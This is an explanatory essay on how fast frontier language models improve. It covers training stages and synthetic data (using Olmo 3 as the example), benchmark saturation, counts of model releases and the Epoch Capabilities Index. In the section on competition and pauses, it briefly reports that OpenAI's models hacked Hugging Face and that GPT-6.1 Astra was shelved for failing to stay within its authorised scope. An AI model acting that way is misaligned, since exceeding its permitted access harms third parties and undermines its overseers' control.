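# The pace of progress in frontier language models and the role of synthetic training data

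## Training stages and the argument from releases to pace

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. The chatbots, coding assistants and autonomous agents of the 2020s run on such models, and a few developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compete to release the most capable one. A *frontier model* is one at or near the best measured capability when it comes out. Developers now release new frontier models within weeks of one another, usually report higher test scores each time, and train many of the models partly on *synthetic data*, which is text that another model wrote or substantially rewrote. Judging how fast capability is growing, and how much of that growth comes from synthetic data, requires some knowledge of how developers build and score models.

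### Tokens, parameters and compute

A model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. Its *parameters* are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine which token it predicts, and training adjusts them. In the first and largest stage, *pretraining*, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a passage from a huge corpus, and the training program adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the actual next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives the example of how much probability a model assigns to "chocolate" after "I really like". The pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, is the prediction error averaged over many tokens, and lower is better.

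Developers measure training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single additions or multiplications. A standard approximation is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its AI rules gives 10²³ FLOP as typical for training a one-billion-parameter model on a large dataset. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities risks and safeguards* cites the report's estimate that the largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025.

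The same compute can train a large model on few tokens or a small one on many. *Chinchilla*, a 2022 study of this trade-off, put the best ratio at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Recent production systems use hundreds or thousands, according to *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), because a smaller model trained for longer costs less to run. Longer training also requires more text. If developers generate that text, EU guidelines require providers to include the compute used to generate it in their training total, as PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports.

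### One model from start to finish

Most leading developers disclose little about their training data, so the stages are easiest to follow in a model from outside the frontier. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that released the data, code and intermediate versions along with the finished models. The larger Olmo 3 has 32 billion parameters. Training its first reasoning version took about 56 days on 1,024 graphics processors, which would cost about $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. By the approximation above, pretraining used about 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the compute used in the largest runs that year. The proportions inside a frontier developer's pipeline may be quite different.

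| Stage of Olmo 3 Think 32B | Amount of material | Where model-written text enters |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens | Nowhere by design |
| Mid-training | 100 billion tokens, in each of two parallel runs | Rewritten web pages and code, question-and-answer pairs, reasoning traces |
| Long-context extension | 100 billion tokens | Exercises inside scientific papers, plus reused mid-training data |
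| Supervised fine-tuning | About 2.25 million examples | Most of the responses |
| Preference tuning | 200,000 pairs of answers | Both answers in each pair |
| Reinforcement learning | About 105,000 prompts | The model's own attempts, some of the tests, some of the grades |

About three quarters of the pretraining mix came from web pages, and most of the rest from academic PDFs and computer code. Ettinger and colleagues call this material natural, though models helped prepare it. Classifiers sorted the web pages by topic and quality, and a text-recognition model transcribed the PDFs. The web crawl runs to the end of December 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared, so it presumably also contains unlabelled chatbot text that people had posted.

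*Mid-training* has no agreed definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses the word for any phase between the two main stages, typically shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning, that mixes specialised data such as mathematics and code with some general text. *OctoThinker* (2025) lists the use of large-scale synthetic data among its purposes and says the term reportedly came from an OpenAI job description of mid-2024. Olmo 3's training first uses large amounts of synthetic text at this stage. Sources that the team marked as synthetic make up about 57.5 billion of the 100 billion tokens. Five billion of those come from Flan, a collection of existing datasets reformatted with templates, so the share written by models is probably closer to half. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3 rewrote mathematical web pages, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini turned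 Reddit threads into multiple-choice questions.

The long-context extension then increased the amount of text the model can process at once from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens. Long documents rarely include exercises that require gathering information from throughout the text, so the team had an older Olmo model write such exercises and inserted them into scientific papers.

*Post-training* covers everything after that, and turns a text predictor into a model that answers requests. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token objective but applies it to example requests with good responses. For Olmo 3 Think, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1 generated most of these responses. Training one model on another's outputs is called *distillation*. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to the same prompt. The team took one answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 and a worse one from a 0.6-billion-parameter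 version, and trained Olmo to favour the first.

The last step is *reinforcement learning* with checkable rewards. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and a *verifier*, an automatic check, gives each answer a reward. In mathematics the verifier compares the result with a known answer and returns 1 or 0; for code it runs the program against test cases. Each answer then receives an advantage,

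A = r − r̄,

where r is its own reward and r̄ the average reward of its group. Training makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more probable and those of answers with a negative advantage less so. Suppose two answers out of eight are correct. The average is 0.25, each correct answer gets +0.75, and each wrong one gets −0.25. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group carries no signal, which is why the Olmo team discarded such groups and also removed problems that the smaller model already solved easily. The developer supplies problems and checks at this stage, and the model generates the rest of its own training material. For open-ended conversation no such check exists, and the team used another language model as the judge, with a grade between 0 and 1.

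A *reasoning model* has learned, mostly through this kind of reinforcement learning, to write out long working before it answers. Olmo 3 Think's answers during reinforcement learning averaged more than 10,000 tokens. Each token takes compute to generate, so a reasoning model uses far more compute on a question than a model that replies in a sentence, and its user can often get a better answer by allowing more working. A test score therefore depends on how much working the model is allowed. Ettinger and colleagues limited all models to 32,768 tokens and noted that some competitors would probably do better with more. The score also depends on the *harness*, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. In Raschka's rough division, pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training gives access to it, and the harness lets the model apply it. A developer can thus improve a product's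 results without redoing pretraining, the most expensive stage, or without any training at all.

The distinctions between training stages may not last. Vintage Data's *Synthetic pretraining* describes generated text moving from post-training into ever earlier phases, blurring the old three-part division. Its author works at Pleias, a company that builds synthetic datasets, and has an interest in that outcome. But the description fits Olmo 3's mid-training mix, which includes instruction data and reasoning traces.

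### Benchmarks and saturation

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, such as the percentage of mathematics problems that a model solves. Benchmarks are useful for comparing models, but the comparison can fail. If test questions have leaked into the training data, which researchers call contamination, a high score may reflect memorization. The benchmark may also have become too easy to separate the best models.

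*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls this second condition *saturation*. A benchmark is saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark appears to allow. If the scores are indistinguishable but not close to that limit, the benchmark has *stagnated*, and a new kind of model may still score higher. The definition of saturation does not include human-level performance, since two models can both outperform people and still differ measurably from each other.

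To put a number on it, they take the gap between the best and the fifth-best score and divide it by the statistical error of that gap, which gives a ratio R. The saturation index is

S = exp(−R²),

close to 1 when the gap disappears into the noise and close to 0 when the gap is large. Take a test of 400 questions on which the best model scores 95% and the fifth 93%. The index comes out at about 0.93, very high saturation on the authors' scale. Much of that is due to one of their choices, however. They treat a test of 400 questions as if it had only 20, the square root, so that very large benchmarks do not dominate the analysis. With all 400 counted, the same two scores give an index of about 0.24, which they would class as low. The formula also contains no term for the ceiling, so five models bunched at 30% would look as saturated as five bunched at 95%, a limitation that the authors acknowledge.

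When a benchmark saturates, progress appears to slow because scores near the maximum can barely rise, even if the models are still improving. A new test can measure further gains, but its scores can't be compared directly with those from the old one.

### From releases to pace

The case for rapid progress often starts from the release calendar. Written out, it has four premises.

1. **Developers release new frontier models at short intervals.** This is false if the intervals look short only because the count includes minor variants and models well behind the best.
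2. **Successive releases score higher.** This is false if new frontier models often fail to beat the best earlier model under the same test conditions.
3. **The scores track capability.** This is false if contamination, training aimed at the tests or larger answering budgets raise scores while performance on unfamiliar work stays where it was.
4. **Whatever produces the gains, synthetic data included, will go on producing them.** This is false if an essential input runs short or yields less and less, as would happen if training on model output degraded later models.

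Therefore, the argument concludes, capability is growing fast and will continue to.

The first three premises concern past progress and the fourth concerns the future, so someone can accept that progress has been rapid and reject the forecast. The argument also has a gap, because the premises don't specify how large each rise in scores is, and frequent releases with small rises are compatible with slow growth. Calling progress "fast" requires a yearly rate, which people often infer from the wrong quantity.

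The number of releases is the easiest measure of pace to observe and the least informative. One pretrained model can yield many products. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists three lines of post-training that start from the same 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base, one for explicit reasoning, one for conversation and one that applies reinforcement learning directly. Extending an existing reinforcement-learning run can also produce a new version number, as it did for Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, which came from another 21 days of training on 224 processors. More frequent releases may mean that research is faster, but they may equally mean that developers now ship improvements in smaller portions.

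Developers usually advertise the gain per release, but its size depends on which earlier model they use for comparison. Suppose developer A's model goes from 50 to 56 points on a benchmark, and a week later developer B's goes from 51 to 57. Each can truthfully announce a gain of six points. Adding the two gains gives twelve, but the best available score has risen only six points, from 51 to 57. Comparing each release with the best earlier model from any developer avoids this double count. Only a *record-setting release*, one that scores above every earlier model on the stated measure, then adds to the total.

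The gain per year is the quantity that the conclusion needs:

gain per year = record-setting releases per year × average gain per record-setting release.

If new models set two benchmark records a year, each six points above the last, the top score rises twelve points a year. Twelve records of one point each give the same pace, although the *release cadence*, meaning how often new models come out, is six times higher. The yearly figure also depends on the benchmark's scale, on which equal gains may not be equal achievements. For example, going from 90% to 95% removes half of the remaining errors, while going from 40% to 45% removes a twelfth.

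## How often new models are released

The argument's first premise is that developers release new frontier models at short intervals. Release dates are public, but the number of releases depends on which models are counted. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list five new Gemini 4 models for the two weeks from 10 to 23 November 2026. Two are cybersecurity versions that only approved organisations can use. Of the other three, Carbon is the most capable, and Neon and Hydrogen are faster alternatives. The count for those two weeks is therefore five if every model is included, three if the cybersecurity versions are excluded, or one if only Carbon is counted.

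### What counts as a release

Developers often launch several sizes of a model under one version number. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, for example, came in variants called Sol, Terra and Luna, which one tracker may count as a single release and another as three.

Counting restricted versions as separate releases can also count the same model twice. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on the same day, and TecAdmin (2026), a technology site that compiled that month's launches, describes Mythos as the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, available only to verified organisations.

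Counting only flagships removes most of this, but "flagship" is a loose term. Since June 2026 Anthropic has sold its top tier under the name Fable, with Opus below it. A count of top-tier models would leave out Opus 5.5, which came out only three weeks after Fable 5.1 and beats it on nearly every test in the benchmark table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page.

Previews make release dates ambiguous. Google gave cyber defenders a preview of Gemini 4 Carbon in late October and made the model generally available on 10 November. Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, and PYMNTS, a business news site, reported that it had overtaken Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmark scores. Carbon therefore seems to have led the index before most customers could use it.

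### Flagship dates since GPT-4

The table below lists the flagship models of four developers, meaning the best general-purpose models each offered to ordinary customers, including numbered updates. It leaves out smaller models, premium "Pro" modes, coding versions and restricted versions. For Google, it uses the date of the first public preview if general release came later or never happened.

| Developer | 2023 and 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 18 November |
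|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (14 Mar 2023), GPT-4o (13 May 2024), o1 (17 Dec 2024) | GPT-4.5 (27 Feb), o3 (16 Apr), GPT-5 (7 Aug), GPT-5.1 (13 Nov), GPT-5.2 (11 Dec) | GPT-5.4 (5 Mar), GPT-5.5 (23 Apr), GPT-5.6 Sol (July), GPT-6 Astra (3 Sep), GPT-6.2 Astra (17 Nov) |
| Anthropic | Claude 1 (14 Mar 2023), Claude 2 (11 Jul 2023), Claude 3 Opus (4 Mar 2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (20 Jun 2024) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 Feb), Opus 4 (22 May), Opus 4.1 (5 Aug), Opus 4.5 (24 Nov) | Opus 4.6 (5 Feb), Opus 4.7 (16 Apr), Opus 4.8 (28 May), Fable 5 (9 Jun), Fable 5.1 (1 Sep), Fable 5.2 (9 Nov) |
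| Google | Gemini 1.0 (6 Dec 2023), Gemini 1.5 Pro (15 Feb 2024) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (25 Mar), Gemini 3 Pro (18 Nov) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 Feb), Gemini 4 Argon (13 Oct), Gemini 4 Carbon (10 Nov) |
| DeepSeek | V2.5 (6 Sep 2024), V3 (26 Dec 2024) | R1 (20 Jan), V3 update (24 Mar), R1 update (28 May), V3.1 (21 Aug), V3.2 (1 Dec) | V4-Pro (24 Apr) |

Most of the dates up to June 2026 match the model list of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities. For later models, the date of Fable 5.1 comes from Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), and the dates of Fable 5.2 and Carbon come from Google Cloud's notes. The date of GPT-6 Astra comes from Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The date of GPT-6.2 Astra comes from FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), a Japanese news digest that cites OpenAI's announcement. The date of Argon comes only from TecAdmin.

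Sources disagree on release dates partly because the date in a model's version name can differ from its launch date. Claude Opus 4.5 has 1 November in its version name but came out on 24 November. Epoch dates Claude 3 Opus to 29 February 2024, the date in its version name, though Anthropic announced it on 4 March. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, suspended it three days later (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026), and later restored it. The table counts this as one release.

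The average gap between flagship releases in a year is the number of days from the first release to the last, divided by the number of intervals between them. Anthropic released six flagships over 277 days in 2026, which makes five intervals averaging about 55 days.

| Developer | Average gap in 2025 | Average gap in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 72 days | 64 days |
| Anthropic | 91 days | 55 days |
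| Google | 238 days (one interval) | 132 days (two intervals) |
| DeepSeek | 79 days | No interval; one release, 144 days after V3.2 |

By this rule, Anthropic's releases clearly sped up and OpenAI's barely did. Google's averages rest on three intervals in total, one of 236 days and another of 28, so they are weak evidence of a trend. DeepSeek's releases slowed down, at least for its largest models.

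A looser rule for which models count gives a larger drop in the average gap between releases. Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, found that Anthropic's average gap fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in the first half of 2026, while OpenAI's fell from 103 to 52 to 35. His list must include more models, because a 29-day gap implies about seven Anthropic releases by mid-July, and the table above has four. The choice of models and the cutoff date determine whether OpenAI's gap shrank by a third or by a ninth between 2025 and 2026.

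### Six counts of the same period

Several other people have counted releases, mostly on blogs and news sites. Their totals are useful as leads if the reader knows how they counted.

Tunguz (2026), a venture investor, counted every model from major laboratories added to the Artificial Analysis catalogue since November 2025. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) is a machine-generated summary of someone else's tracker, covering public language models from ten laboratories, and Keenable does not vouch for its accuracy. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), in the Hindi-language newspaper Amar Ujala, reported 44 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between January and 18 November 2026. Segreto's list has 67 flagships from seven developers since March 2023 and counts a developer's same-day launches as a single model. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release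 cadence* (2026) covers five developers and excludes what it considers minor updates.

Epoch's count is the strictest. It includes only record-setting releases on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score estimated from many benchmarks together.

| Count | What it includes | Approximate releases per month |
|---|---|---|
| Tunguz | All models from major laboratories | 20 (November 2025 to August 2026) |
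| Keenable | Public language models from ten laboratories | 8 (January to July 2026) |
| Amar Ujala | Models from four companies, with sizes counted separately | 4 (January to mid-November 2026) |
| Segreto | Flagships from seven developers, one per launch day | 3.5 (January to mid-July 2026) |
| SwiftAlerts | Flagships and major versions from five developers | 1.4 (year to June 2026) |
| Epoch AI | Record-setting models only | 0.6 (February 2024 to June 2026) |

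The broadest count is more than thirty times the narrowest, mostly because the counts use different rules for which models to include. Amar Ujala's list, for example, has 14 models from OpenAI and 11 from Google, but only five of the OpenAI models and three of the Google models are flagships by the rule used above. The rest are smaller sizes, cheaper versions and a coding model.

The number of models of all kinds released rose steeply and then levelled off at a high rate. Keenable's figures are 21 releases in 2023, 55 in 2024, 84 in 2025, and a rate of about 94 a year for the first seven months of 2026. Segreto found that the average gap between flagships across the whole field fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in early 2026. Tunguz found no upward trend, which is compatible with these figures because Tunguz's series starts in November 2025, after most of the increase.

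Segreto also says that his figure for the whole field largely reflects how many developers are competing. If seven developers each release a flagship every 56 days, at staggered times, a new one appears every eight days on average. Adding an eighth developer would shorten that gap to seven days without anyone working faster. He still extrapolates the trend to one new model a day by around 2030. I would put no weight on that projection, since much of the trend came from new developers entering the field.

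SwiftAlerts avoids this problem by counting each developer's releases separately. By June 2026, Anthropic had roughly tripled its yearly rate to six major releases, and OpenAI had more than doubled its rate to five. Google had released four in the past year after a flat 2025, while DeepSeek had released two and Meta none. SwiftAlerts therefore concluded that Anthropic and OpenAI were accelerating and the other three were not. The flagship table supports the finding of acceleration for Anthropic and, more weakly, for OpenAI.

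However, the figure for Meta is wrong. SwiftAlerts in June and Segreto in July both wrote that Meta had released no frontier model since Llama 4 in April 2025. Epoch dates Meta's Muse Spark to 8 April 2026 and gives it an ECI of 154.6, close to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 155.1. SwiftAlerts says it leaves out point releases, yet names GPT-5.5 as an example of a major version. A developer's yearly total is only five or six, so errors and judgement calls of this size matter.

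### How often the lead changes

GPT-4 held the highest ECI for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in early 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models took the lead, including Claude 3 Opus, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to Epoch. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at 98 days.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead "changed hands 17 times". Many of those changes were between models from the same company, so the lead passed from one company to another fewer than 17 times. OpenAI's o1 replaced its own o1-mini at the top, GPT-5 replaced o3-pro, and GPT-5 Pro replaced GPT-5. Epoch AI found in a separate comparison with China that every leading model has come from the United States, so none of DeepSeek's flagship models counts as a record.

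The record-setting models also differ greatly in how much they raised the top score. By the scores in Epoch's list, the successive record-holders after GPT-5 were GPT-5 Pro (up 0.5 points), Gemini 3 Pro (3.0), GPT-5.2 Pro (1.3), GPT-5.3 Codex (1.1), GPT-5.4 Pro (2.1) and GPT-5.5 Pro (3.4). Most are premium or coding versions that a count of flagship models leaves out.

Several flagship models did not set a record. GPT-5.1 scored slightly below GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.5 came out six days after Gemini 3 Pro and scored almost four points lower. Fable 5, which Anthropic presented as the start of a new generation, scored 161.0, just below GPT-5.5 Pro's record of 161.3.

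That last gap is small compared with Fable 5's confidence interval, which runs from 158.2 to 169.2, so Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro are tied on this index. Epoch counts any increase as a change of leader and notes that some leads would last moderately longer if it required a statistically significant difference. It also ranks past models by their current estimated scores, which shift a little as it adds benchmarks. The seven-week median therefore somewhat understates how long leads last, but I don't think a stricter rule would show recent models leading for close to a year, as GPT-4 did.

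The first premise holds in a modest form. By mid-2026, a new model took the lead every month or two, and OpenAI and Anthropic each released a flagship about every two months. The stronger claim that intervals are still shrinking quickly is true of Anthropic's flagships, but of little else under a strict rule.

### The same pace in larger or smaller steps

Even if the time between releases has really shortened, that does not necessarily mean progress is faster, because the yearly gain also depends on how much each model improves on the last. A developer whose best internal model improves steadily by 15 index points a year can release three models in that year, each 5 points better than the last, or twelve, each 1.25 points better.

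The two schedules do differ in how far the public model falls behind the internal one. Right after a release the difference is zero, and it grows until the next. On average it is

average shortfall = ½ × yearly gain × interval between releases in years.

With three releases a year, the average shortfall is ½ × 15 × ⅓ = 2.5 points, and with twelve it is about 0.6. Monthly releases therefore give customers better models sooner. A developer that switches from three releases a year to twelve also reduces the shortfall by about two points, which makes public progress look faster during the switch but not afterward.

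Segreto points out that developers stopped saving their improvements for an annual flagship and began to ship point releases, a change they can make only once. A switch like this probably explains part of the shorter gaps since 2024. It also creates more records that are hard to tell from noise, because a step of 1.25 points on the ECI is far smaller than the confidence interval of a typical frontier model, which is roughly ten points wide.

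Large gains are less frequent. Tunguz found that gains of at least three points on the Artificial Analysis index came about 3.5 months apart. At 20 models a month, that is about one large gain for every 70 releases. That index uses a different scale from the ECI, so the sizes of the gains aren't comparable, but both sources show a few large gains among many small ones.

Developers rarely say which releases share a pretrained model, but training dates offer a hint. According to TecAdmin, GPT-6.2 Astra's knowledge ends on 18 May 2026, six months before its release and well before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI must have been working on successive models in parallel or building them on a common base, as the Olmo team did when it extended an existing reinforcement-learning run. Either way, the 75 days between the two Astra releases don't show how long the second model took to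 make.

### Competition and pauses

A rival's launch can also change a release date. In late 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" after Google released Gemini 3. GPT-5.2 followed on 11 December, 28 days after GPT-5.1, the shortest gap between OpenAI flagships in the table. According to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI launches new ChatGPT model focused on providing 'professional' assistance*, Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, said that the extra resources had helped but were not why the model came out that week. Her denial is hard to check, but GPT-5.2 scored almost four ECI points above GPT-5.1, and OpenAI is unlikely to have produced all of that gain in four weeks. Competition probably affected the release date more than the speed of the research.

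Releases also clustered in November 2026, when Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released flagship models within nine days. The release rate for that month alone would be much higher than for the summer, when Google released no flagship.

Safety problems can slow releases, but the 2026 pauses had surprisingly little effect on release dates. In August OpenAI slowed its frontier development after its models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model in the world'*, GPT-6 Astra still came out a little under two months after GPT-5.6, which is about OpenAI's usual interval. Engadget suggested that Astra might be the company's last major model for a while. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in September, but the company still released GPT-6.2 Astra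 in November.

OpenAI's rivals were also moving quickly, and Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) judged that OpenAI's pace of releases had fallen behind theirs. But a pause in training mainly delays models that are still in training. If the developer has a finished model in reserve, the pause may not affect release dates until months later, or at all.

### Models that exist before their release, or without one

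Models exist before they are released, and the delay varies. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and made it available 117 days later. *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic gave a limited group access to Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026, two months before it released Fable 5 to the public. According to Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months*, leading closed laboratories sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

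OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October 2026. Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the launch because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The public sequence therefore goes from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. The table shows 75 days without a new OpenAI flagship, although the company had a new model ready for testing within the first four weeks.

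If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra in October, its average gap between releases in 2026 would have been 51 days instead of 64, and its acceleration since 2025 would look much more convincing. A single launch decision can change the apparent trend this much without any change in what OpenAI's researchers had built. OpenAI would have to disclose how capable GPT-6.1 Astra was and how much of it went into GPT-6.2 Astra.

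These delays distort the measured pace only when they change. If every model waited four months, each would appear four months late, but the measured pace would be correct. If the wait fell from four months to two over a year, the public would see fourteen months of progress in twelve. If safety testing lengthened the wait from two months to four over a year, the public would see only ten months of progress.

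## Combining benchmark scores into a rate of progress

The argument's second and third premises are that successive releases score higher and that the scores track capability. Calculating a yearly rate of progress also requires a scale on which gains from different tests and years can be added together, which percentages on a single benchmark don't provide.

### Why percentage points mislead

Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve as models improve. A model that is far too weak for a test scores near zero, and early improvements barely show. Scores climb quickly once the model's ability is close to the test's difficulty, then flatten near 100%. The usual formula for such a curve is the logistic function,

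σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)),

where x is the model's ability minus the test's difficulty. At x = 0 the model scores 50%. One unit of extra ability takes it to 73%, a second to 88%, a third to 95% and a fourth to 98%. The four steps in ability are equal, but the gains are 23, 15, 7 and 3 percentage points, which is why progress appears to slow as a benchmark saturates. At the bottom of the curve, a rise from 2% to 5% represents about as much improvement as the rise from 50% to 73%.

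### One scale for models and benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used this curve to place models and benchmarks on a single scale. Three of the five authors work at Epoch AI and two at Google DeepMind, which paid for the work. Their formula for the score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)).

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, α_b, determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard has a steep slope, because a model that can answer one of them needs only a little more capability to answer nearly all of them.

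The method can compare models that share no benchmark. Suppose every slope is 1, and models A and B score 50% and 73% on benchmark 1. A's capability then equals the benchmark's difficulty, and B's is one unit higher. B scores 27% on benchmark 2, so its capability is one unit below that benchmark's difficulty. Model C has a score only on benchmark 2, and that score is 50%, so its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. If the difficulty of benchmark 1 is set to zero, A's capability is 0, B's is 1 and C's is 2. C would therefore be expected to score 88% on benchmark 1.

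Real scores are noisier, and the slopes are unknown too. Ho and colleagues therefore used a computer to search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that came closest to reproducing all the scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. They used 179 models and 38 benchmarks, and left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the 6,802 in a complete grid.

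They also had to fix a zero point and a unit, because adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty changes none of the predicted scores. They gave WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, so it doesn't force newer models to rank higher.

On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 2.09 and GPT-5 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, they would score about 17%, 59% and 93%. To check the method, Ho and colleagues compared predicted scores with actual ones. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the predictions accounted for 81% of the variation on average.

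The capability of the best available model rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another, or a little over four months of progress at that rate.

### The index since GPT-4

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a continuously updated version of the same estimates on a more readable scale. According to Globaia, an organisation that charts the index, Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the distance between models is meaningful. Those two models are 0.84 apart in the original units, so one unit equals about 24 ECI points. The rate of 0.55 units a year is therefore about 13 ECI points a year, with a range of 11 to 16.

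Globaia used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index until November 2026. It switched because version 5 of that index re-scored only the newest models and could no longer show progress since 2023.

The table gives some of the record-setting models in Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026.

| Release | Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | Fixed |
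| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 | Fixed |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

These data also allow a direct test of the second premise. A developer's new flagship almost always scores higher than its previous one. Among the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google flagships listed earlier, 24 can be compared with their predecessors, and the newer model scored higher in 22 cases. The exceptions are GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 followed o1 but was not a reasoning model.

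The record is much weaker when each flagship is compared with the best earlier model from any developer. The three companies released 19 flagships between January 2025 and July 2026, and only eight scored higher than every earlier model. Three of those eight did so by less than 0.3 points, which is well within the error. The second premise, as stated, therefore fails for most flagships, although the top score still rose steadily.

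Epoch extended its trend line for reasoning models beyond June 2026 to predict later record scores. The line gives 165.3 (90% range 162 to 171) for 3 September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Epoch's page on that model lists its score as 167. The line gives about 168 (range 164 to 174) for mid-November. *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) reported on 26 November that the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI were tied at about 174, the top of that range.

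A rise from 162.5 to 174 in just over five months would be about twice the usual rate. But both scores are uncertain by several points, and they come from different editions of the index. Re-estimates between editions can change the order of models with similar scores. Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2 in Epoch AI's data from around the end of 2025, but slightly behind it by September 2026.

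### The acceleration in 2024

Epoch AI estimated that the index rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, an increase in the rate of roughly 90%. The earlier rate relies on data going back to December 2021, and Epoch warns that its estimates for models from before 2023 are highly uncertain.

Ho and colleagues had found the same break with their original scale. The rate rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a factor of 1.95, which is just under the factor of two they had set as the threshold for detection. They also tested the method on simulated data in which progress never accelerated, and it detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average. They therefore recommend it only for flagging changes that need other evidence.

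Epoch AI's later analysis leaves out models from before 2023 and separates reasoning models from the rest. Its estimated rate is 14 points a year for record-setting reasoning models since September 2024, and 6 points a year for non-reasoning models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. When the first reasoning models came out, their trend line was already almost five points above the trend line for non-reasoning models, so the change was a single jump followed by a faster rise.

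The jump may also explain why the break appears in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. A line that can change slope but cannot jump has to start rising faster before the jump to fit the higher scores after it. Progress may instead have already sped up with models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The estimates for that period are too imprecise to distinguish between these explanations.

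### Four measures and eight curves

A single index with an uncertain break is weak evidence, so Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures. Two were the ECI and the logarithm of the time horizon, the evaluation organisation METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete. The other two were an index built from several mathematics benchmarks and a measure from WeirdML V2, in which models write code to solve classification problems.

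The researchers fitted eight candidate curves to each measure. One was a single straight line, meaning constant progress. Another was a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others. A third was a line with at most one bend, placed by a statistical rule. The remaining five all steepened over time, from a slight logarithmic upturn through quadratic, power-law and exponential growth to a hyperbola,

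y = a + b / (t₀ − t),

which goes to infinity at the date t₀ and so represents a technological singularity.

A flexible curve can match past data closely and still predict badly, so they fitted each curve to the early data only and measured its errors on later models. For the ECI, the first round used data up to June 2024. They then added one observation, fitted the curves again, and repeated this to the end of the series. They had decided in advance to compare the curves mainly by the average size of their errors over the next six months. They also removed observations to see whether a different curve would then perform best.

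They also prepared the data in four ways, and the main conclusions were the same in all four. One of these filled in daily values between record-setting releases, so that progress wouldn't look fast in a period just because it had many releases.

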